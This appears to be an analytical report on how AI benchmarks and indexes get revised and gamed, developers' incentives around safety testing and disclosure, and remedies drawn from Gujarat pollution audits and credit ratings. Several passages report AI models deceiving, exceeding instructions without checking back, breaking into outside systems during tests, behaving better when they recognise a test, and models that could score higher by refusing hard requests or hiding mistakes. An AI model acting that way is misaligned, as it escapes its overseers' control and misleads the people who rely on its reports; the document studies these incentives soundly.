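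Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore fell mostly because the tests got harder in areas where it was weak. Gaming may also have raised its old score somewhat, particularly on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Testing it on new terminal tasks of the same general kind would show whether it did, but v5 kept the same 66 tasks.

### Rules that change what they measure

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study what happens when someone keeps revising a predictive rule that people react to. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict, as when a credit downgrade pushes a borrower towards default. The usual response is to refit the rule to new data periodically, but those data reflect people's reactions to the previous rule.

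Suppose a bank finds that its loan applicants overstate their incomes by $10,000 on average, so it subtracts $10,000 from every stated income. Applicants find out and exaggerate by an extra 50 cents for each dollar the bank subtracts. The bank now finds an average exaggeration of $15,000 and subtracts that instead, and the cycle continues. The table shows the average exaggeration the bank finds in each round, in thousands of dollars, for these applicants and for applicants who add $1.20 for each dollar subtracted.

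| Round | Applicants add 50 cents | Applicants add $1.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 53.7 |
| Eventually | 20 | keeps growing |

In the first case, the distance from the final figure halves every round, so the bank can soon stop revising its rule, whereas in the second case it can never stop.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this. They write θ for the rule and D(θ) for the data that people produce in response to it. Revising the rule means choosing

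next θ = the rule with the smallest average error on D(current θ)

Three numbers determine whether this settles down:

- ε is the most the data can shift when the rule changes by one unit.
- γ measures how sharply the error rises as the rule moves away from the best fit. A large γ keeps each new rule close to that fit.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change when the rule or the data change.

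If the response ε is below γ/β, repeated revision always settles on a single rule, and each round multiplies the distance from that rule by at most εβ/γ. The bank uses squared error, so β and γ are equal and the limit is 1. A response of 0.5 is below this limit, and 1.2 is above it.

Above the limit, revision may still settle, but it isn't guaranteed to. In one of the paper's examples, the rule swings between two extremes forever because the outcome is always the opposite of what it predicts. Traffic forecasts could behave like this if every driver took whichever road the forecast said would be clear.

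A rule can settle and still be a bad one. The bank now estimates the exaggeration accurately, but applicants overstate their incomes by twice as much as they did at the start, and the bank deducts $20,000 from an honest applicant's real income. It might do better to check payslips. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the rule that revision settles on can be arbitrarily far from the best available rule.

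Some of this applies to an AI index. Each revision responds to models that developers built with the previous version in mind. Private questions should reduce ε, because developers can't tune a model as closely to questions they haven't seen. If Artificial Analysis no longer needed to revise its index, that would not prove that the index measured the right things.

The mathematical guarantee doesn't apply here, though, because the theory assumes that the same rule always produces the same data, however often it is used. If Artificial Analysis brought back GPQA Diamond, it would not get the spread of scores it saw in 2024, because models have improved since then and have had time to learn the questions. Even if developers ignored the index, its tests would keep losing their ability to separate models as the models improved.

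An evaluator also has no outcome data comparable to loan defaults for fitting its weights. And replacing one benchmark with another is a discrete change, while the theorem concerns adjustments that can be made arbitrarily small.

Developers' responses may also change abruptly. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that performative prediction assumes people respond smoothly to a rule and does not model what they want. In the earlier simple model of a developer's choices, a small rise in the value of a test point could move all of the developer's effort from real ability to the test. No one has measured ε for AI developers, so we can't tell which side of the limit they are on.

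### Which tests survive?

A test that every leading model passes can't help rank them, so evaluators keep the questions that some of those models fail. CritPt v2 has 70 physics problems. Before adding it to the index, Artificial Analysis removed 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts.

Removing easy questions makes the gap between models look larger, even though their abilities haven't changed. Opus 5.5 scored 61% on the remaining 40 problems and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45%, a gap of 16 points. If both would have solved the other 30, they would score 78% and 69% on the full set, a gap of 9 points. The same thing happens whenever an evaluator drops a saturated benchmark, and it probably explains part of the growing gap between open-weight and closed models.

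A test chosen to separate the leading models may also be useless for comparing cheaper ones. Most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tried on Terminal-Bench-Science scored below 10%. A small business might still use IFBench to see which of two cheap models follows instructions better. Artificial Analysis said it would keep running IFBench, but the result no longer affects the headline number.

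Hard tests don't stay hard for long either. The best score on CritPt was 11.5% in January. By late October, GPT-6 Astra had scored 72% on the hard subset of CritPt's successor, although models could by then run code while solving the problems. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for creating meaningful new benchmarks (Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*). If he is right, evaluators will keep falling behind developers.

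The other pressure is commercial, because companies buy AI models to do office work and write software, and also buy subscriptions from Artificial Analysis. The January revision removed competition maths and added spreadsheet tasks, and VentureBeat described it as a move towards work "that people actually get paid to do".

The trend since then has been less steady. If GDP.pdf counts as office work, office and customer-service tasks went from 34% of the index in June to 40% in September and 25% in October. Coding went from 24% to 20% and then to 25%. Tasks done step by step with software tools, in any field, grew most in October. They made up 50% of the index in June, 40% in September and 60% in October, when scientific research tasks joined the coding and office ones.

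The index leaves out abilities that may matter just as much to some users. Artificial Analysis tests models on health questions, legal work and languages from Arabic to Yoruba, but reports those results separately. The headline index mainly tests English text, so a developer that made its model much better in Swahili would not raise its score.

### Adjusting the votes and abandoning a benchmark

Arena's users write its questions, so Arena can't make them harder. Its best-known revision, style control, changes the ranking calculation to adjust for the length and formatting of answers. When Arena's researchers introduced it in August 2024, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Some betting contracts now require rankings with style control applied.

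This kind of revision has a big advantage over replacing a test because Arena can apply the new formula to votes it already has. Every model gets a new rating at once, and readers can compare the rankings before and after, knowing that any change in a model's rank comes only from the adjustment.

Deciding what to subtract is harder. A longer answer may win because it looks impressive, or because it includes a step that the shorter one left out. If better models also tend to write more, the adjustment will remove some of the credit they deserve. The adjustment also covers only the features that Arena measures, so a developer that can no longer gain from bullet points might try a friendlier tone.

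A public benchmark that stands alone is harder to revise, because no one controls how people use it. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after finding faulty problems and memorized solutions, but others were free to keep reporting them. OpenAI may also have had an interest in dropping the test. A month earlier, VentureBeat had pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher on it than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The flaws were real regardless, but a developer in first place would have had less reason to look for them.

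Artificial Analysis can drop a test from its index overnight, and everyone who quotes the index then uses the new version. That makes an index easier to repair than a single benchmark, but also gives one private firm considerable power over what developers work on.

### One scale for old and new models

Frequent revision makes it hard to track progress over time. Raschka (2026), who maintains an online gallery of AI models, found pages for 87 of them on Artificial Analysis' site in early November, but only 15 had a score under v5 of the index. He warns that comparing scores across versions mixes changes in the tests with changes in the models. The website Globaia stopped using the index for its chart of AI progress because v5 covered only the newest models.

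Artificial Analysis launched a second index alongside v5 to deal with this. Its Progress Index puts old and new models on one continuous scale, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. Epoch AI already had a similar scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The idea is close to Arena's ratings, except that models play against tests instead of each other:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

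Here, s measures how sharply a test separates strong models from weak ones. The method works out how hard each test is from the scores of models that took several tests, so nobody has to decide that.

For example, suppose s is 1 and a model scores 73% on an old test and 27% on a new one. By the formula, its ability is 1 unit above the old test's difficulty and 1 unit below the new test's, so the new test is 2 units harder. A later model takes only the new test and scores 50%, so its ability equals that test's difficulty. It is therefore 1 unit better than the first model and should score about 88% on the old test.

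Leaked answers given to one model can distort the ability estimates of others through these links. Suppose the first model would have scored only 50% on the old test without leaked answers. The new test is then 1 unit harder than the old one, not 2, so the calculation overestimates the later model's ability by 1 unit, even though that model had no leaked answers. Using many models that took both tests reduces this error, unless most of them had seen the same leaked answers.

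The units have no natural meaning. Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum score. It recalculates the whole scale as new results arrive, so a model's score can shift by a few points even if nobody retests it. Linking benchmarks also can't measure anything they all leave out, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that benchmarks rarely capture the complexities of the real world.

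A continuous scale gives a steadier measure of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, a question v5 raised. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed models on average, or 8 points on its scale, which is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A delay in months is also easier to interpret than a gap of 3, 12 or 26 index points.

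Individual scores are still quite uncertain. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.6 at 152 (range 148 to 159) and GPT-5.5 at 158 (range 155 to 166). These ranges overlap, although the two models were 12 points apart on the June version of the Intelligence Index.

### The cost of secret questions

If a test is private, outsiders can't check whether its questions are any good. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because the problems and solutions were public. HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up version of the original exam, made with help from researchers outside the project. The cleanup would have been much harder if the questions had been secret.

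Private tests contain errors too. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience for v5, it corrected or removed ambiguous or wrong questions that had counted towards every model's score since January. In November it regraded every model on CritPt v2 after the test's creators improved the grading. In both cases readers had to rely on the people in charge of the test to notice the problem and fix it.

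A few mistakes can matter because some of the private tests are small. The hard subset of CritPt has 40 problems and a weight of 10%, so each problem counts for a quarter of a point on the index. Four faulty problems that favoured one model would add up to a full point, which was the gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra when v5 came out.

Secrecy also makes it harder to argue about what a test measures. A law firm can read the tasks in GDP.pdf and decide whether they resemble its own work, but it has to trust a description of the full set of AA-Briefcase tasks. Artificial Analysis publishes sample tasks from AA-Briefcase and a public subset of AA-Omniscience, which it adjusted so that models score about the same on the public and private questions. Readers can judge the style of the questions from these, but they can't look for mistakes in the unpublished ones that determine the scores.

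Private questions may not stay private, either. To test a closed model, an evaluator normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers, and to do so again for every new model. The developer could then search its records for the questions, though it would still have to work out the answers. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this to the tests in the index, but the risk grows each time a test is reused.

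FrontierCode's tasks are private but come from real open-source projects, so a model with internet access might find the actual solution. The grading software checks for this and gives a score of zero to any attempt it catches. Cognition has the full set of tasks, though it sells its own coding agent and so has a stake in the results.

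## What happens when safety results carry a price?

A developer whose model does badly on a safety test may have to delay it, pay for extra safeguards or cancel it, whereas after a bad score on a coding benchmark the developer can release the model anyway and advertise a different benchmark. The developer, which would lose money from a bad safety result, usually runs the test itself and decides how much of the result to publish, so it has most of the control over whether anyone finds the problem.

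### When a developer may prefer not to look

Suppose a new model will earn $300 million a month. There is a 20% chance that it has a serious fault, which one more round of testing would find. Fixing the fault would take two months and cost $600 million in lost sales. If the developer releases the model with the fault, there is a 30% chance of an accident that would cost the developer $1 billion and other people $2 billion.

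| If the fault exists | Average cost to the developer | Average cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Find it and fix it | $600 million | $600 million |
| Release the model anyway | $300 million | $900 million |

Fixing the fault is better for everyone together, but releasing the model is better for the developer.

Knowing about the fault wouldn't hurt the developer if it could ignore the result. But if it has promised to act on bad results, or has staff who would object if it didn't, the extra round of testing costs it 20% of the $300 million difference, or $60 million on average. So a strict promise makes a bad result more likely to stop a release, but it also gives the developer a reason not to look for faults. If the accident would cost the developer itself $3 billion, though, releasing the faulty model would cost it $900 million on average, and it would want to find the fault.

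A developer with a bad result must also decide whether to publish it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that keeping quiet can be self-defeating. Suppose safety results are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers know every developer has a result. If customers assume that a silent developer is average, at 50, every developer above 50 will publish. Those still silent then average 25, so those above 25 publish too, and the process repeats until only the very worst have any reason to stay silent.

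Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that this argument fails if customers can't tell whether a silent company has a result at all. If half the developers in the example never ran the test, customers can't assume that a silent developer got the worst score, and a developer that scores below about 41 does better by saying nothing. Customers of AI developers usually face this uncertainty, because outsiders seldom know which tests a company ran.

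### Signs of these incentives in practice

A developer with these incentives might test too little, ask questions too narrow to produce bad news, set its danger thresholds late, or describe its findings too gently. The evidence is strongest for the last of these, because outsiders have sometimes been able to compare what a company published with what it knew.

Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which Anthropic let METR read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor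 of 1.97, and suggested that calling this about two would have been more informative than calling it below two. The public sentence was accurate, but most readers would probably have pictured a smaller number.

Anthropic also wrote to Congress about the break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests. It blamed a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", meaning goals its developers did not intend. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that includes the letter. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and in September it assessed the models' behaviour as misaligned. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

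But Anthropic has also published things that made it look worse. Its August report raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. The report also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers, or automatic filters, that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other unflattering disclosures, including that agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. He gives the company credit for these disclosures, assuming it did not leave out anything worse.

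The evidence on late changes to thresholds is harder to interpret. A threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company has promised stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which contains its thresholds, after its Astra model had come close to the highest one for cybersecurity. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had updated two thresholds since its previous report, one for AI that automates AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic also dropped a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends that change as necessary for flexibility.

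The motive for the rule change isn't well documented. The timing is well documented, but it fits both a company that wanted to avoid its own rules and one that had just learned they were badly written. OpenAI also accepted new costs during the same period, since its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to its computing bill, according to Constantin.

A company doesn't need to move a threshold if nobody can tell whether its model has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

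Anthropic's February 2026 report is an example of testing too narrowly. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, based partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and people are bad at judging such things about their own work. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". It asked only whether AI could take over research completely, and so missed the danger that AI might greatly speed it up first.

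METR still agreed with the report's conclusion because later evidence supported it, but it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. One miscounted answer could easily be an honest mistake, and a narrow question may reflect a lack of better methods. But a weak survey is more likely to pass internal review if its result is convenient.

There is little direct evidence that developers deliberately test less to avoid bad news. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Some testing is thin. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, a set it had kept small to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model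 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set the limit. METR said it would need more hard tasks, so in this case tests were lacking as well as willingness or time.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). This is the clearest public case of a developer withholding a product because of a safety result.

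It is unclear how much the cancellation cost OpenAI. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. But GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI had released two other models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. Customers waited weeks for a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

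The faults were also bad for business. A company that lets an AI agent handle its accounts doesn't want one that lies about what it has done or opens programs without permission. In terms of the earlier example, OpenAI and its customers would have borne more of the cost of an accident, which made the safe choice cheaper. A model that was perfectly obedient but too helpful to people building biological weapons would be a harder test, because most paying customers would never notice the problem.

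OpenAI also confirmed the decision only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it that day. It might have announced the cancellation anyway, but a developer that quietly drops an unannounced model has no obvious reason to tell anyone. It's even harder for outsiders to see when a company gets a similar result and releases the model, because they might never learn about the test. Known cases can therefore show that developers sometimes act on bad results, but not how often.

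The cancellation came soon after a larger interruption. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. An unreleased model had reached outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test, and there were early signs that Astra might be highly dangerous in the wrong hands. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company moved resources to safety work.

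OpenAI later said the pause had hurt its competitive position, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals, and proposed that all developers follow the same rules. The argument is sound, but it also suits OpenAI, which had just slowed down, because shared rules would slow its rivals too.

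By November OpenAI had made some of these checks routine. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes running alignment tests, which look for behaviour the developer did not intend, before its own staff can use a model, then monitoring the model more closely and following a process for disclosing incidents. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Testing before internal use is a real change, because a model can do damage inside a company even if the company never sells it. It may also slightly reduce what a company loses from a bad result, since the company can stop the model before promising customers a launch date.

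### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has let METR read parts of its safety evidence that the public can't see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR says none of its conclusions changed during Anthropic's review.

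METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, a reason that will weaken as models become more capable. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk.

Some of the examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report concerned its monitoring of its own models. They led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, because describing what a monitor misses can help people evade it. But a company trying to look safer than it was would also withhold such examples, and the public can't tell which motive is at work.

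The next review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had more access and more redactions. The evaluators spent eleven weeks examining test scores, training records and interviews with researchers, but did not try the unreleased models themselves. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

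Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help rival developers speed up. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. The reason is plausible, since a method that doubles the speed of research is worth a great deal to a competitor. It also means that as this risk grows, evidence about it becomes more commercially valuable and so harder to publish.

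METR could at least say where redactions affected its conclusions, and Anthropic could not rewrite those conclusions. Readers still have to rely on METR's judgment, in its words, "much more than would be ideal". The same problem will presumably arise with the outside auditors that six companies have agreed with the White House to hire by the end of December.

### When a warning is also an advertisement

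A worrying safety result can also make a product more attractive to buyers. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Security firms would pay for that ability, and OpenAI also advertised Astra as "state-of-the-art" in cybersecurity, among other fields.

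This gives a developer a reason to publicize some dangerous abilities, and perhaps to exaggerate them. The incentive is strongest when the dangerous ability is also what customers want to buy, as in cybersecurity. A finding of deception doesn't help sell a model, because almost no customer wants a model that deceives them. If developers respond to these incentives, they will report more about what their models can do and less about whether the models behave well.

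OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for models at the "Critical" level, so a "Critical" finding is costly to the company and more believable than an ordinary boast. Amodei similarly lists Anthropic's delay of its Mythos model among the steps that were costly to the company, while conceding that people could suggest ulterior motives for each one. A company that restricts a powerful model loses sales, but it also signals to everyone that the model is powerful.

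Investors have reacted to such news. Cybersecurity shares fell sharply on at least two days in early 2026 after news about Anthropic.

| Date | News | Share prices that day | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Anthropic launches Claude Code Security, which finds flaws in software and suggests fixes | CrowdStrike −8%, Cloudflare −8%, Okta −9% | +0.7% |
| 27 March | Fortune reports on a leaked draft about the unreleased Claude Mythos | CrowdStrike −6%, Palo Alto Networks −6% | −1.7% |

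The market's movement explains part of CrowdStrike's fall in March but none of its fall in February. If the stock normally moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the S&P 500, its abnormal return was about −9% in February and −4% in March.

Neither the February news nor the March news isolates the effect of a safety test result on investors. The February news was a product launch, and investors had already been selling software shares for weeks because they feared AI would replace the products. The March news was closer to a safety finding, because the leaked draft warned that Mythos could make cyberattacks much easier. But the draft also described the model as a large advance, and investors may have reacted to that.

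A dangerous model might not hurt these companies, since more attacks should mean more demand for protection. In April, Anthropic also gave CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks early access to Mythos so they could use it for defence. The falls suggest that investors saw Anthropic mainly as a competitor. Anthropic had no listed shares at the time, so there was no matching gain to measure.

### Arena's Alignment Index

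In October 2026 Arena announced the Alignment Index, a public ranking of how well models behave, together with its latest funding round. The index combines three signals and covered 27 models at launch, using more than 90,000 sessions. It compares rival models by one method and gives developers a commercial reason to care about behaviour, which they had previously reported mostly in their own system cards.

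The number of sessions limits what the index can detect. If Arena divided them equally, each model had about 3,300. A model that misbehaved in one session in 50 would do so about 67 times, which is enough to compare it with others. But if it did something dangerous once in 10,000 sessions, the chance of seeing no example at all would be

(1 − 1/10,000)^3,300 ≈ 72%

A popular model with a million sessions a day would do the same thing in about 100 of them. Even a perfect record over 3,300 sessions would rule out only failure rates above roughly one in 1,100, at 95% confidence. The index can therefore reward developers for fixing common faults, such as ignoring an instruction, but buyers can learn very little from it about rare disasters.

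A developer might also improve its score without making the model safer. If the index penalizes visible mistakes, a model could score higher by refusing difficult requests or by not disclosing its mistakes. Whether this would work depends on how Arena detects such behaviour, and the index is too new for anyone to have studied how developers respond. Arena's conflict of interest applies to this ranking too.

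A safety ranking alone can't show a buyer whether a model is safe enough, because even the top-ranked model may be unsafe for the buyer's purpose. The buyer also needs a standard for what counts as safe enough. Ability rankings don't have this problem, because a model that is twice as good at coding is usually worth more to a programmer, even if it is only second best.

### What a listed developer must tell investors

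Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026. Fortune reports that the company's structure gives outside shareholders almost no control, so they would struggle to remove directors who delayed a profitable model. But shareholders can still sue if the company misleads them, so its statements about safety create a new legal risk.

American securities law is mainly concerned with material facts. Under a 1976 Supreme Court test, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts consider both its probability and its size, following a 1988 case, *Basic v. Levinson*. If a fault has a 10% chance of forcing a developer to withdraw its main model, and withdrawal would reduce the company's value by 30%, the expected loss is 3%, or $15 billion for a company worth $500 billion. There is no fixed cut-off,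 but the company's lawyers would find it hard to call that fault unimportant. A small change in a benchmark score would usually be much easier to dismiss.

The strictest rules cover the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material falsehood or misleading omission in it without proving that anyone intended to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably, but the company can't use that defense.

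Suppose an investor buys at the offering price of $100, and the shares are worth $70 when she sues. She can claim up to $30 a share. If the company proves that $20 of the fall had another cause, such as a drop in all AI shares, she gets $10. Both sides would normally use an event study to argue about how much of the fall had another cause, and simultaneous news would complicate it just as it complicates the studies of model releases.

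Statements elsewhere, possibly including a system card, come under a different rule, 10b-5, which requires investors to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under this rule over silence alone. The omission has to turn something the company said into a misleading half-truth. A developer may therefore be liable if it says its model "passed our safety tests" and omits the one it failed, but may not be if it never mentions the tests.

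The law discourages misleading claims more than it discourages silence. A cautious lawyer might therefore cut specific claims from a system card, which would leave readers knowing less. Vague statements such as "we take safety seriously" carry little legal risk, because courts usually treat them as too general for investors to rely on.

Many safety conclusions are also opinions. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Omnicare*, a sincere statement like "We believe the risk is low" can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it reached that opinion and a reasonable investor would have expected a firmer basis. A company that based its view on a small staff survey would be safer if it said so. In a 2021 case about Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a warning can also mislead investors if it describes a risk as something that might happen when it already has. After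 the July incidents, a developer in Anthropic's position shouldn't warn that its models might break into real systems without adding that they already have.

Legal duties may also encourage companies to promise less. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets California's AI transparency law and a European code of practice, but it uses its separate Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a similar separate document, and Calvin complains that it contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. A developer has good reason to keep voluntary promises out of a document that regulators can enforce, but outsiders then have less power to hold the developer to the promises that matter most.

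### How complete are system cards?

Developers also decide which models get a system card and when. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety card about three weeks later. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April, it said the model didn't need a separate card because it was not at the frontier. OpenAI alone made that judgment about the risk, though it may have been reasonable.

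AI developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on how much they reveal about their data, computing power, models and the models' effects. Part of the drop came from changes to the index, because the researchers had revised their questions and added companies. Scores in 2025 ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, which suggests that a company can disclose much more than most do and stay in business.

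The gaps are larger for agents, AI products that carry out tasks with software tools. The 2025 AI Agent Index examined 30 agents and found that 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Only four had a system card of their own. Some of the others run on models that have cards, but those cards may not cover how the model behaves when it can send emails or spend money.

These studies count what companies disclose, which is easier than checking whether the disclosures are accurate. A long model card can still omit the one test the model failed, and outsiders can't count tests they don't know about. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. Anthropic's own report lists as a limitation that this may be more common than the company believes.

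Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to know whether training made the models safer or taught them to do well on those benchmarks. Customers can check a coding score by using the model, but if an alignment score is wrong, the first clear evidence may be an accident.

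## Which remedies have been tried, and did they work?

The best evidence on how to make evaluators more honest comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where researchers changed the rules for a random half of the factories in a trial. Credit rating reforms affected far more money, but the United States introduced many of them together just after a financial crisis, so their effects are harder to separate. Most remedies for AI evaluation are still proposals.

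### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat requires factories that could pollute heavily to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Under the usual rules, the factory chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

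- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Other engineers returned to some of the plants and repeated the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Many of the reported figures were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed.

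Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules and kept misreporting at the others, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from hiring more honest people.

The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group. This average drop was modest, and most of it came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator could close them. The experiment therefore stopped evaluators from skewing their results to keep clients, and it led the rated parties to improve what the test measured.

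Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so it is hard to credit any one of them. Suppose an auditor saves $500 by inventing readings instead of taking them, and keeps a client worth $4,000 by passing the plant. A repeat reading has a 20% chance of exposing the auditor, who would then lose $10,000 of other work.

| Rules | Gain from a false report | Expected penalty | What the auditor does |
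|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | $4,500 | $0 | Misreports |
| Random assignment and central payment only | $500 | $0 | Misreports |
| Repeat readings only | $4,500 | $2,000 | Misreports |
| All of these | $500 | $2,000 | Reports honestly |

With these figures, the parts work only in combination. If exposure cost the auditor $30,000, repeat readings alone would be enough. We can't tell from the experiment which case is closer to conditions in Gujarat.

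More inspection alone doesn't necessarily help. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a companion experiment by the same researchers, in which the regulator visited some plants about twice as often as usual and their pollution barely changed. The regulator had already been concentrating on the worst offenders, so the extra visits mostly went to plants it had little reason to punish.

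The Gujarat method suits AI benchmarks better than AI safety reviews. Engineers agree on how to measure soot, and the law sets a limit, so a second auditor can check the first one's reading. A second evaluator can likewise rerun a coding benchmark, but two competent teams could examine the same model for signs of deception and honestly reach different conclusions. Random assignment also requires a pool of roughly interchangeable auditors, and few organizations can yet audit a leading AI developer from the inside.

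### Taking credit ratings out of the rules

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required American regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules. This remedy is aimed at the link between scores and trading, because investors who aren't required to sell after a downgrade can decide whether to believe it.

There is some evidence that it worked. A company that Moody's rated as investment grade and S&P rated as junk had good reason to seek a third rating, usually from Fitch, because the rules often used the middle of three ratings. *The Game Changer* found that companies near the boundary became less likely to seek a third rating after the Act, and that a third rating had a much weaker effect on the interest they paid. This suggests that Fitch's ratings had mattered partly because of the rules, since changing the rules should have made little difference if only the information in the ratings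 mattered.

The effect of removing ratings also depends on what replaces them. In 2009, American insurance regulators stopped using ratings to decide how much capital insurers needed against many mortgage securities, and hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate losses instead. PIMCO was close to an assigned evaluator, because the issuers didn't choose it. Becker, Opp and Saidi found in *Regulatory Forbearance in the US Insurance Industry* that insurers then kept more downgraded mortgage securities and bought riskier new ones. The cause may have been the new rule rather than PIMCO's estimates, because insurers now needed capital only for the losses PIMCO expected, not for worse ones.

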